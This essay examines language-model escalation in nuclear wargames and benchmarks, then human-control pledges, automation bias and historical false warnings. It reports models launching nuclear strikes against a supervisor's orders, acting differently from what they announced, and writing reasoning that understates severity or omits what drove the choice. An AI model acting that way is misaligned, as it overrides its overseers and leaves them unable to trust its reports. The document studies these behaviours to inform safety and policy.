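Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five models act for fictional nations, with options ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. They also describe a 2025 study of 12 later models by Xu and colleagues. Some of these models disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes, and models with better reasoning were no safer.

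Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the scenario. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show which group would have been quicker to use nuclear weapons.

### A tournament between three models

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the most widely reported experiment. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

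On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne had given each option a score between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions. Generally, the side with the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. To simulate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with an action one to three steps more severe.

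Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. The models' mildest action was to return their forces to their starting positions, in about 7 per cent of choices.

The 95 per cent figure probably needs correcting. It covers games in which a model chose any action scored at 450 or above. A tactical nuclear strike scores 450, but two higher-scoring actions, at 850 and 950, are threats against cities or preparations to attack them. A model that only made threats or preparations could therefore count as having used nuclear weapons. Payne mentions three cases in which a model made strategic threats although the nuclear threshold had not been crossed, so the share of games with an actual strike may be lower.

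All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action that the accident rule raised to the maximum. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a similar pattern in other simulations, where nuclear use was usually limited and most games ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining.

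GPT-5.2 escalated more and won more often when a scenario had a deadline. Without a deadline, it reached the 450 level in only one of six games, and it lost all four of the games it played against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight games and won six. Payne suggests that training on human ratings had made the model reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance.

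The deadline may not be the whole explanation, because the games with deadlines also had different plots. In one, the models were told that the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that "Success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations." In another, they were told that defeat would destroy their political system. Payne acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

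### How often models choose nuclear weapons

A much larger test produced far lower rates of nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios. About half were about escalation, and the rest covered arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Each escalation scenario was a single question about what a state should do, with five possible answers: don't escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. The researchers varied the state and some of the wording, then asked every version five times with the answers in random order. They collected about 380,000 responses.

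Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its responses on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. Models that were restrained in one area were not always restrained in another. Claude, for example, was among the least forceful models in a crisis but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

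Part of the gap between 2 per cent and 95 per cent comes from what the two studies counted. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 31 choices between the two sides. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be:

1 − (1 − 0.02)³¹ = 0.47, or 47 per cent

The choices in a real game are not independent, because each side reacts to the other and a crisis can escalate. But the calculation shows that a low rate per answer is not very reassuring if a headquarters consults a model repeatedly during a crisis. It also shows that Payne's figure does not mean the models chose nuclear weapons on most turns. An appendix to Payne's study lists 28 choices at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also made such a choice on the last turn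 of every game, the total would be only about 11 per cent of all choices.

### The same question, a different answer

For decision support, the benchmark's more worrying result is that the models were inconsistent. On average, each of the eight models gave the same answer to an escalation question in all five runs only 43 per cent of the time. In 24 per cent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear answer in others.

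| Model | Same answer in all five runs | Nuclear in some runs, non-nuclear in others |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, and two headquarters each ask it the same question once. The chance that exactly one of them receives that recommendation is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32 per cent. Neither would know that the model could have given the other answer. Engineers could remove the randomness from the model's output so that it repeats the same answer, but this would only hide how close it had been to giving a different one. Staff would learn more if the model were asked many times and they were shown the full spread of answers. Consistency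 also does not guarantee caution, since Gemini was both the most consistent model in the benchmark and the one that chose nuclear use most often.

Recommendations also depended on which country the model was advising. Averaged across models, 31 per cent of answers for North Korea involved a nuclear threat or nuclear use, compared with 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because some states do threaten early nuclear use, and the models sometimes cited national policies such as China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. But the difference could mislead an American staff that used one model both to advise its own side and to predict North Korea's moves. The model would tend to portray North Korea as the more aggressive side before anyone gave it evidence about the crisis.

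Newer models may show the same sensitivity, though the evidence is an informal test by a writer. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Despite the title, this scenario did not involve nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese or Iranian. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, so results from one model may not hold for another from the same company.

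Adding sentences to the prompt affected the answers less than the choice of country did. When Jensen and colleagues added that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as an option, the share of nuclear answers rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 each for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

The language of the prompt can have a much larger effect. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move of a board game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. The prompt told them that their leadership expected them to win and that a launch would bring immediate victory without retaliation. Each model played three versions of the game in four languages, with 30 runs of each combination. Five models launched in more than two thirds of runs in every version and language,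 even when they were going to win anyway. The Claude models launched less often, especially in Japanese. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When it was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese.

In a further experiment, Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in, using the version of the crisis that the model was already winning. The question was always in English, yet an instruction to do all its analysis in English raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent. An instruction like this could easily end up in the set-up of a military planning tool, and nobody would expect it to affect the advice.

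### Whether the reasoning matches the choice

Payne's models often acted differently from what they had announced. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 kept close to their announcements a little under three quarters of the time, and Gemini half the time. When the stakes were low, Claude did roughly what it had announced in 84 per cent of cases, but 70 per cent of its mid-level actions were more severe than announced. The announcements were messages to an opponent in a game that allowed bluffing, so the mismatches show that the models could deceive an adversary, but not that their private reasoning misrepresented how they chose.

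The private reasoning also sometimes fitted the choice poorly. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and, on the same turn, threatened to destroy the opponent's cities. In several games, GPT-5.2 noted that its restraint was failing but continued with it. It once described a series of tactical nuclear strikes, one of the five most extreme of the 30 available options, as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". A leader who read only that description might not realise how severe the option was.

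Payne argues that the models' reasoning influenced their decisions. Each model had to write its assessment and forecast before deciding, and the program fed this text into the decision, so the text could not be a later justification of the choice. Behaviour also matched the reasoning in some respects. Claude, for example, gave reasons for threatening cities but not attacking them, and it never attacked them. Payne concedes that GPT-5.2's behaviour in the games without deadlines complicates the argument.

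Tests with planted hints have shown that reasoning written before an answer can still leave out what determined it, so the order of writing doesn't show whether the reasoning led to the choice. A stronger test would be to change the reasoning and check whether the choice changed. Touchent's experiment comes closest to this, since the language of the reasoning had a large effect while the question stayed the same. The content of the reasoning was also correlated with the choice. In the 30 English runs in which Claude Sonnet was already winning, it launched in 1 of the 13 where it had used moral terms such as "civilians", and in 11 of the 17 where it hadn't. Touchent cautions that this does not show that the moral language caused the restraint.

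### From a game to a real crisis

The models may have escalated because they were playing a game. Touchent chose a board game partly because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. A model that destroys an imaginary country to win a game might decline to advise a government to destroy a real one. But models can't reliably tell a game from reality, and the Claude models that broke into real companies' systems failed to do so. Military staffs also do much of their planning through exercises and hypothetical cases, so a model might have no clear sign that a crisis was real.

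The rules of a game can also push players towards escalation. Payne's scoring generally rewarded the side that took the more severe action, and GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline against another model because of its restraint. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ran a game in which two nuclear-armed states had a border dispute. The models set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told the side with the new weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms.

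League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives, rather than the models, may cause escalation, but they stress that a few runs of each version cannot prove it. The rules can't fully explain escalation, because different models behaved differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself in Payne's tournament, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons. The benchmark's models also differed almost threefold in how often they chose nuclear options in the same scenarios. Objectives can still matter a great deal, since a real planning staff would normally give a model one.

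A third explanation is the models' training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. War fiction could have a similar influence, though none of these studies measures it. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings might explain the models' restraint in Japanese, but no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki.

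If Panda and Reddie are right, the concern remains, because a model would bring the same training to a real crisis. Their explanation is also incomplete. Payne considered the objection that the Cold War setting had primed the models, and replied that three models with the same briefing had behaved in three different ways. Some models may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the current situation. In Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the game.

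People escalate in wargames too. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the American game Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange in 1983, and the shock helped turn US policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play through the same scenarios, so their results cannot show that models are more dangerous advisers than humans. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained leaders during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, but also that the human taboo against nuclear use might be weaker than it looks, since no crisis has yet put enough pressure on it to break it.

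Panda and Reddie's main objection is that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how people would fight a nuclear war. This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict what a president would do. It matters less for decision support, where officials need to know how the model itself behaves.

### What a fairer test would need

League and Dawson propose an experiment that could separate the effects of the game's design from those of the model. Researchers would run one model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying only whether the model had a fixed objective and whether it chose from a list. They could then repeat the experiment with other models, which is essential because running one model a thousand times measures its tendencies precisely but cannot show whether they are sensible.

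A realistic test would also let a model ask for more information, consult allies or recommend waiting for another sensor. In a small sample, Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed answers, and the models did so in 12 of 64 responses on escalation. Across the whole benchmark, most of the models' alternatives combined listed options or attached conditions to them, and only one included a nuclear element. In one of Payne's games, Claude was told that an enemy first strike was imminent. It pointed out that the intelligence had "significant gaps" and opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. An adviser should show this kind of caution after an unconfirmed warning, but Claude had also been told that hesitation meant destruction.

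A fairer test would also give experts the same scenarios, so that researchers could compare their choices, and how often they agreed with one another, with the models' results. Jensen and colleagues want this comparison and also recommend testing the complete system an office would use, including its instructions, documents and tools, because it may behave differently from the model alone. Researchers would have to repeat the test after each update, and most of the models in these studies already have successors.

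Even a well-designed wargame might not be enough to approve a model for use. Matlin (2026), in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that no wargame that relies on language models should inform planning or crisis response without a safety case, a documented argument that outsiders can audit. One danger is that when the same model plays and referees, it decides both what a player attempts and what happens as a result, so people can mistake its assumptions for findings. Matlin would use such games as stress tests, in which a bad recommendation reveals a problem but a good one does not prove that the model is safe.

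## What human control requires when the machine cannot be questioned

Several governments have promised that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. Their pledges rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but most offer much less protection against a person who orders a launch because of a machine's error.

### What states have promised

In a working paper submitted in July 2022 to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's nuclear review of October 2022 similarly promised to keep a human in the loop wherever an action is "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. With a human in the loop, an action cannot go ahead until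 a person approves it.

Both pledges cover warning and intelligence because they include the word "informing", but neither document defines which actions are critical. Software already identifies missile plumes and calculates most trajectories. It would be odd to call these steps non-critical, but if they are critical, a person who looks at the result on a screen must count as being in the loop.

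Congress chose narrower wording in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The safeguards it lists are the functioning of the weapons, the checks that an order is genuine, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". It does not list the information that leads to those decisions. The provision sets no test that a system must pass and no penalty for ignoring it. A stronger bill, introduced in 2023, would have barred federal spending on nuclear launches by autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. It covered launching and targeting but not warning, and Congress did not pass it.

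On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the only such statement the United States and China have made together, and it covers only that decision. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 refers more broadly to keeping weapon systems under human control. That wording could include conventional drones as well as missiles, but it is vaguer about what a person must do in a nuclear crisis.

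The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, is the most demanding text, but nuclear-armed states rejected it. It demands human control and oversight over entire nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The preamble mentions shortened response times, misleading outputs and automation bias. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine did not flag. The preamble describes it as affecting training data and the design of algorithms, but it mainly affects the people who use the systems.

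The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. In the earlier committee vote, Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*. *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* (2026), an analysis from the Singapore research school RSIS, notes that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained.

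France, Britain and the United States therefore voted against a text that approvingly quotes their own promises. The vote doesn't show that they have abandoned those promises. On the same day, only five countries voted against a more general resolution on military AI and five abstained, and France and Britain were in neither group. They probably objected to the UN setting terms for nuclear command in particular. General Assembly resolutions are not binding in any case.

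Resolution 80/23 also put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. In early December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for these weapons to stay under human control, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*. No nuclear power attended their conference.

The table shows how each text applies to two cases. In the first, a machine launches a weapon without an order. In the second, a leader orders a launch because of a false machine warning that nobody could check.

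| Text | Launch without an order | Order based on an unchecked false warning |
|---|---|---|
| US-British-French paper, 2022 | Violation | Depends on which actions are "critical to informing" |
| US nuclear review, 2022 | Violation | Depends on the same phrase |
| US defence act for 2025 | Violation | No violation |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Violation | No violation |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | Violation | Unclear |
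| UN resolution, 2025 | Violation | Probably a violation, if "command, control and communications" includes early warning |

### What an approval is worth

In the second case, a person approves the order but cannot judge the information behind it. Approval requires authority, a working communication link and a valid code, but judging a warning requires a reason to accept or reject it that does not come from the machine.

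A person's approval is evidence that a warning is true only if that person approves true warnings more often than false ones:

value of an approval = share of true warnings approved ÷ share of false warnings approved

An officer's approval multiplies the odds that a warning is true by the ratio of the officer's approval rate for true warnings to the rate for false ones. If the officer approves 95 per cent of both, the ratio is 1 and the president learns nothing from the approval. If the officer approves 90 per cent of true warnings and 30 per cent of false ones, the ratio is 3. An officer who sees only the machine's output will tend towards a ratio of 1, because a convincing false warning looks the same as a true one.

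### Trusting the machine too much

In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving an answer, some participants received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied how thoroughly the analyst or system had supposedly been tested, and some of the suggestions were wrong.

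Participants who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course on AI meant to make officers more careful might therefore make them more trusting. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the experiment cannot show how often a trained watch officer would defer to a machine.

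Experts are vulnerable too. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
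| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Great | 82% | 45% |

These results give a rough value for an approval. The least experienced radiologists agreed with about 80 per cent of the correct suggestions. When a suggestion was wrong, they were wrong 80 per cent of the time, so they agreed with at most 80 per cent of the incorrect ones. The value of their approval was therefore at least 80 ÷ 80, or 1. For the most experienced, it was at least 82 ÷ 55, or about 1.5. The true values may be higher, because radiologists who were wrong did not always make the same mistake as the supposed AI.

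Suppose that officers caught errors as well as the most experienced radiologists did, and that a missile alarm had a 1 per cent chance of being real, as in the earlier warning-system example. At a value of 1.5, an officer's approval would raise that chance to about 1.5 per cent. In the same example, an alarm from a second sensor with independent errors raised it to 99 per cent. Mammograms differ from missile warnings, and the radiologists knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. But the gap is so large that even a much more careful officer would be a poor substitute for separate evidence.

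### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operated Patriot batteries, which track aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire interceptors automatically. The software used rules written by hand, so in principle an engineer could have explained every classification, but the crews had no time for explanations.

On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the software had classified the descending aircraft as a radar-homing missile. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery lacked communication links that would have given it a wider view of air traffic. The Patriot crew thought they were the target and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Inquiry members noted that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly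 and trust the system. They also thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

Ten days later Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre writes in his 2018 book *Army of None* that an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready as a precaution. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, even though none of the people in the loop had ordered it to shoot.

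In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. The board also pointed out that with 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 batteries, the Patriots had had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. By that measure, their errors were extremely rare. But the batteries engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. Because crews were used to seeing the system work, they had little practice at noticing its errors.

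More human involvement doesn't remove the problem if those people are mistaken about their equipment. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The two jets that the cruiser targeted appeared as "unknown" instead of friendly. The sailors were using their own judgement, but investigators blamed the shootdown partly on their "false belief" that the network and the identification equipment were working properly.

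### Does an explanation help?

Officers may trust a machine too much because they can't see how it reached its answer, but in experiments, explanations often make such overtrust worse.

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people classify product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong. The same year, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments in which about 3,800 people estimated apartment prices using a statistical model simple enough to follow. Participants who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes than those who could not, apparently because the extra detail overloaded them.

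Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found a more hopeful result in 2023, in experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find the way out of a maze, and an AI system suggested an exit. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggestion easy to check, for example by highlighting the proposed route, participants relied less on wrong suggestions. A person can check whether a highlighted route runs through a wall without trusting the system that drew it.

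An explanation helps if a person can use it to check the answer with less effort than working it out alone. If it is only another claim from the same machine, it gives people another reason to accept the answer. This difference explains much of the disagreement between the studies. In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found both effects with language models. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, but people relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or contradicted itself.

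For missile warning, the equivalent of the highlighted route would be a pointer to raw data that an officer can examine, such as a radar track. A written argument that an adversary is about to attack gives the officer nothing similar to check, and the earlier tests of written reasoning suggest that it may omit what actually determined the conclusion.

Making people think first is another way to reduce over-reliance. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues made some participants commit to an answer before they could see the machine's, or made them wait for it. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who simply received an explanation, but they liked these designs least. In a headquarters with a few minutes to assess a warning, a built-in delay would also use up some of that time.

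### Rejecting a machine that is right

An officer trained to doubt every output would reject correct ones more often. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even after seeing it forecast better than a person. The participants were more forgiving when a human made similar mistakes.

Professionals also undervalue good advice from machines. In a 2023 experiment, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists predictions from an AI system that was more accurate than most of them. On average, the radiologists did no better with the predictions than without them. They gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own readings, and treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same X-ray. Dratsch's radiologists trusted false suggestions too much. Both problems can exist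 in one profession, since people who can't tell when a machine is right may follow it when it is wrong and ignore it when it is right.

In the best-known military example of people disregarding correct data, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members, under stress and expecting an attack, reported that it was descending towards them.

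In nuclear warning, rejecting a correct alarm could be disastrous, most of all for a state that relies on missiles in fixed silos. Doubting every alarm also does not separate true alarms from false ones any better than trusting every alarm. If an officer approves 5 per cent of true warnings and 5 per cent of false ones, an approval does not make a warning more likely to be true. Its likelihood ratio is 1, the same as if the officer approved every warning.

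### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report prepared with a chatbot almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed this on CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. No nuclear command system was involved and nobody put nuclear forces on alert. The only nuclear element was the cargo that the report wrongly described.

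The Israeli outlet Ynet's retelling of the CNN story, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), gives the fullest account of the error. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts from government databases and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

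According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the vessel. Armed personnel got ready to board, and military aircraft took off. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely and discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They stopped the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

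All of this rests on anonymous sources. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which quotes the CNN story at length, cites four people familiar with the episode for the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them described the boarding party, and two described the aircraft. Only one called the report "entirely false" and said that it had "almost started a war". The claim about nearly starting a war is that person's opinion, since nobody can know how China would have responded to a boarding.

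The many other news reports all repeat CNN's, so they add little confirmation. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN's questions, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. It is also not known which chatbot the analyst used, whether it was a commercial or government system, what made officials re-examine the false report, or how long it had circulated.

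If the account is right, people were in control throughout. An analyst chose to ask the chatbot and send out its answer. Commanders chose to act on it, and other officials chose to stop. A boarding would have satisfied any rule requiring a person to approve the use of force.

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. A reader can recognize a chatbot's answer on an analyst's screen and might ask where it came from. In the standard format, the answer looked like an intelligence professional's work, and nothing showed a commander that it needed checking. Shanahan's warning about unnoticed AI in nuclear assessments describes the same problem.

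Officials could correct the mistake because they still had time and could check the report against the cargo manifest, which existed independently of the chatbot's reading of it. They could also have let the ship sail on while they looked again, at little risk. A president deciding whether to launch under attack would have far less time and would risk much more by waiting.

Some evidence suggests the case was not unique. *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (Geo News, 2026) reports that CNN's sources mentioned similar errors elsewhere in the intelligence agencies and warned that pressure to work faster could lead analysts to accept AI conclusions without enough checking. The sources also told CNN that the armed forces have no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when choosing targets. They did not say how many errors there were,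 so outsiders cannot tell whether they are common or whether analysts working without AI make fewer.

Checking also takes people who know how to do it. Shanahan, quoted in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, sees no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. But he also said that the targeting profession had withered over two decades and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

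### Petrov and the 97 per cent

In 1983, the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning to be false. If a trained neural network had replaced the old software, his display might have read "attack, 97% confidence".

This is less far from the real case than it seems. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that his system had rated the reliability of its alarm as "highest", and he overruled it anyway, partly because the system was new and had reported only five missiles. To overrule the neural network for equally good reasons, he would need to know:

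- whether alarms marked 97 per cent have turned out to be right 97 times in 100, or whether the figure is just a score that the network produces;
- how many of the test cases behind that figure were attacks;
- whether those tests included a night like this one, with the sun at this angle to the satellite and the clouds;
- whether the network has already taken into account that there are only five missiles;
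- what evidence has not passed through the network, and when more will arrive;
- what his superiors can see, and what they will do if he tells them to wait.

The proportion of attacks in the tests could greatly change what the 97 per cent figure means. Suppose the developers tested the network on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, and its 97 per cent readings were right 97 per cent of the time. Such a reading would multiply the odds of an attack by 97 ÷ 3, or about 32, so what Petrov should believe would still depend on how likely an attack was before he saw the reading.

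| Chance of an attack before the reading | Chance after it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 25% |
| 1 in 10 | 78% |
| 1 in 2 | 97% |

The display is correct only in the last row. In September 1983, when tensions were high, reasonable officers could have disagreed about which row described their situation.

The number of missiles is even harder to interpret. Petrov saw five as a reason for doubt, because so small an attack made no sense to him. A network could treat the same number as stronger evidence of an attack. If it counted each launch as independent evidence and multiplied the odds by 32 each time, it would multiply them by about 35 million in total, even though sunlit clouds had caused all five. But Petrov could not be sure that the network had made this mistake. Its developers might have trained it to treat small attacks as unlikely, in which case the 97 per cent would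 already include his objection, and he would be wrong to count it again.

He would also find it harder to doubt the network if it had worked well for ten years, although that record would be weak evidence of how it would perform on an unusual night. A heat map might not help him either, because he could see that a bright patch had triggered the alarm and still not know whether the patch was a rocket plume or a cloud.

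If he calls the alarm false, his superiors have to weigh a figure of 97 per cent against a lieutenant colonel's doubts. They might overrule him if they can see the same display, and if he is wrong, everyone will know that he ignored the machine. Petrov told the BBC that his colleagues were all professional soldiers trained to give and obey orders, and that his country was lucky to have him on duty that night. He may have been unfair to them, but a safeguard is weak if it depends on who is on duty.

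A human in the loop would stop the network from launching anything by itself. Several more people would have to agree to a launch, but if they all relied on the same display, each extra approval would add very little evidence. To reject the warning for a good reason, at least one of them would need evidence from outside the network, the authority to call the attack unconfirmed, and time to wait.

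Soviet ground radars could have supplied that evidence, but only later in the missiles' flight. If Petrov's leaders had insisted on a decision before then, he would have had only the display and his own idea of what an American attack would look like.

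## How a malfunction could lead to nuclear war

In 1983, a false satellite warning could have led to an order to fire if Petrov's superiors had believed it. Most malfunctions would never get that far. Whether one does depends partly on how leaders respond to the error, how the other side reacts, and how much each state thinks it would gain by firing first.

### The incentive to strike first

Strategic stability usually means a situation in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first, according to Chernavskikh and Palayer's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), 2025). But the historian Francis Gavin complains that people often use the term without defining it, according to the Texas National Security Review (2025).

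In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a RAND Corporation study, Geist and Lohn (2018) distinguish three kinds of stability. First-strike stability means no state can launch a surprise attack without fearing devastating retaliation. Crisis stability means leaders can get through a confrontation without escalating it. Arms-race stability means neither side has a military advantage worth exploiting. These aims conflict. A huge automatic retaliation would be an excellent deterrent to a surprise attack, but Geist and Lohn call it "a recipe for disaster" in a crisis.

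A simple calculation shows what the incentive to strike first depends on. Suppose leaders think there is a probability p that the enemy is about to attack. If they wait, their expected losses are p times what they would lose in that attack. If they fire first, they are certain to suffer whatever retaliation the enemy can still manage. Firing first reduces their expected losses only if

p > losses after firing first ÷ losses if the enemy fires first

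If the enemy's submarines would survive any attack, striking first would barely reduce a country's losses, and its leaders would have to be nearly certain that an attack was coming before firing first made sense. If a first strike could halve the retaliation, the threshold would fall to 50 per cent. This formula leaves out other things leaders care about, including the people they would kill, but it separates two effects of AI. A false warning raises leaders' estimate of the probability of an attack, while a system that can find hidden missiles lowers the threshold for firing first, even when it works perfectly.

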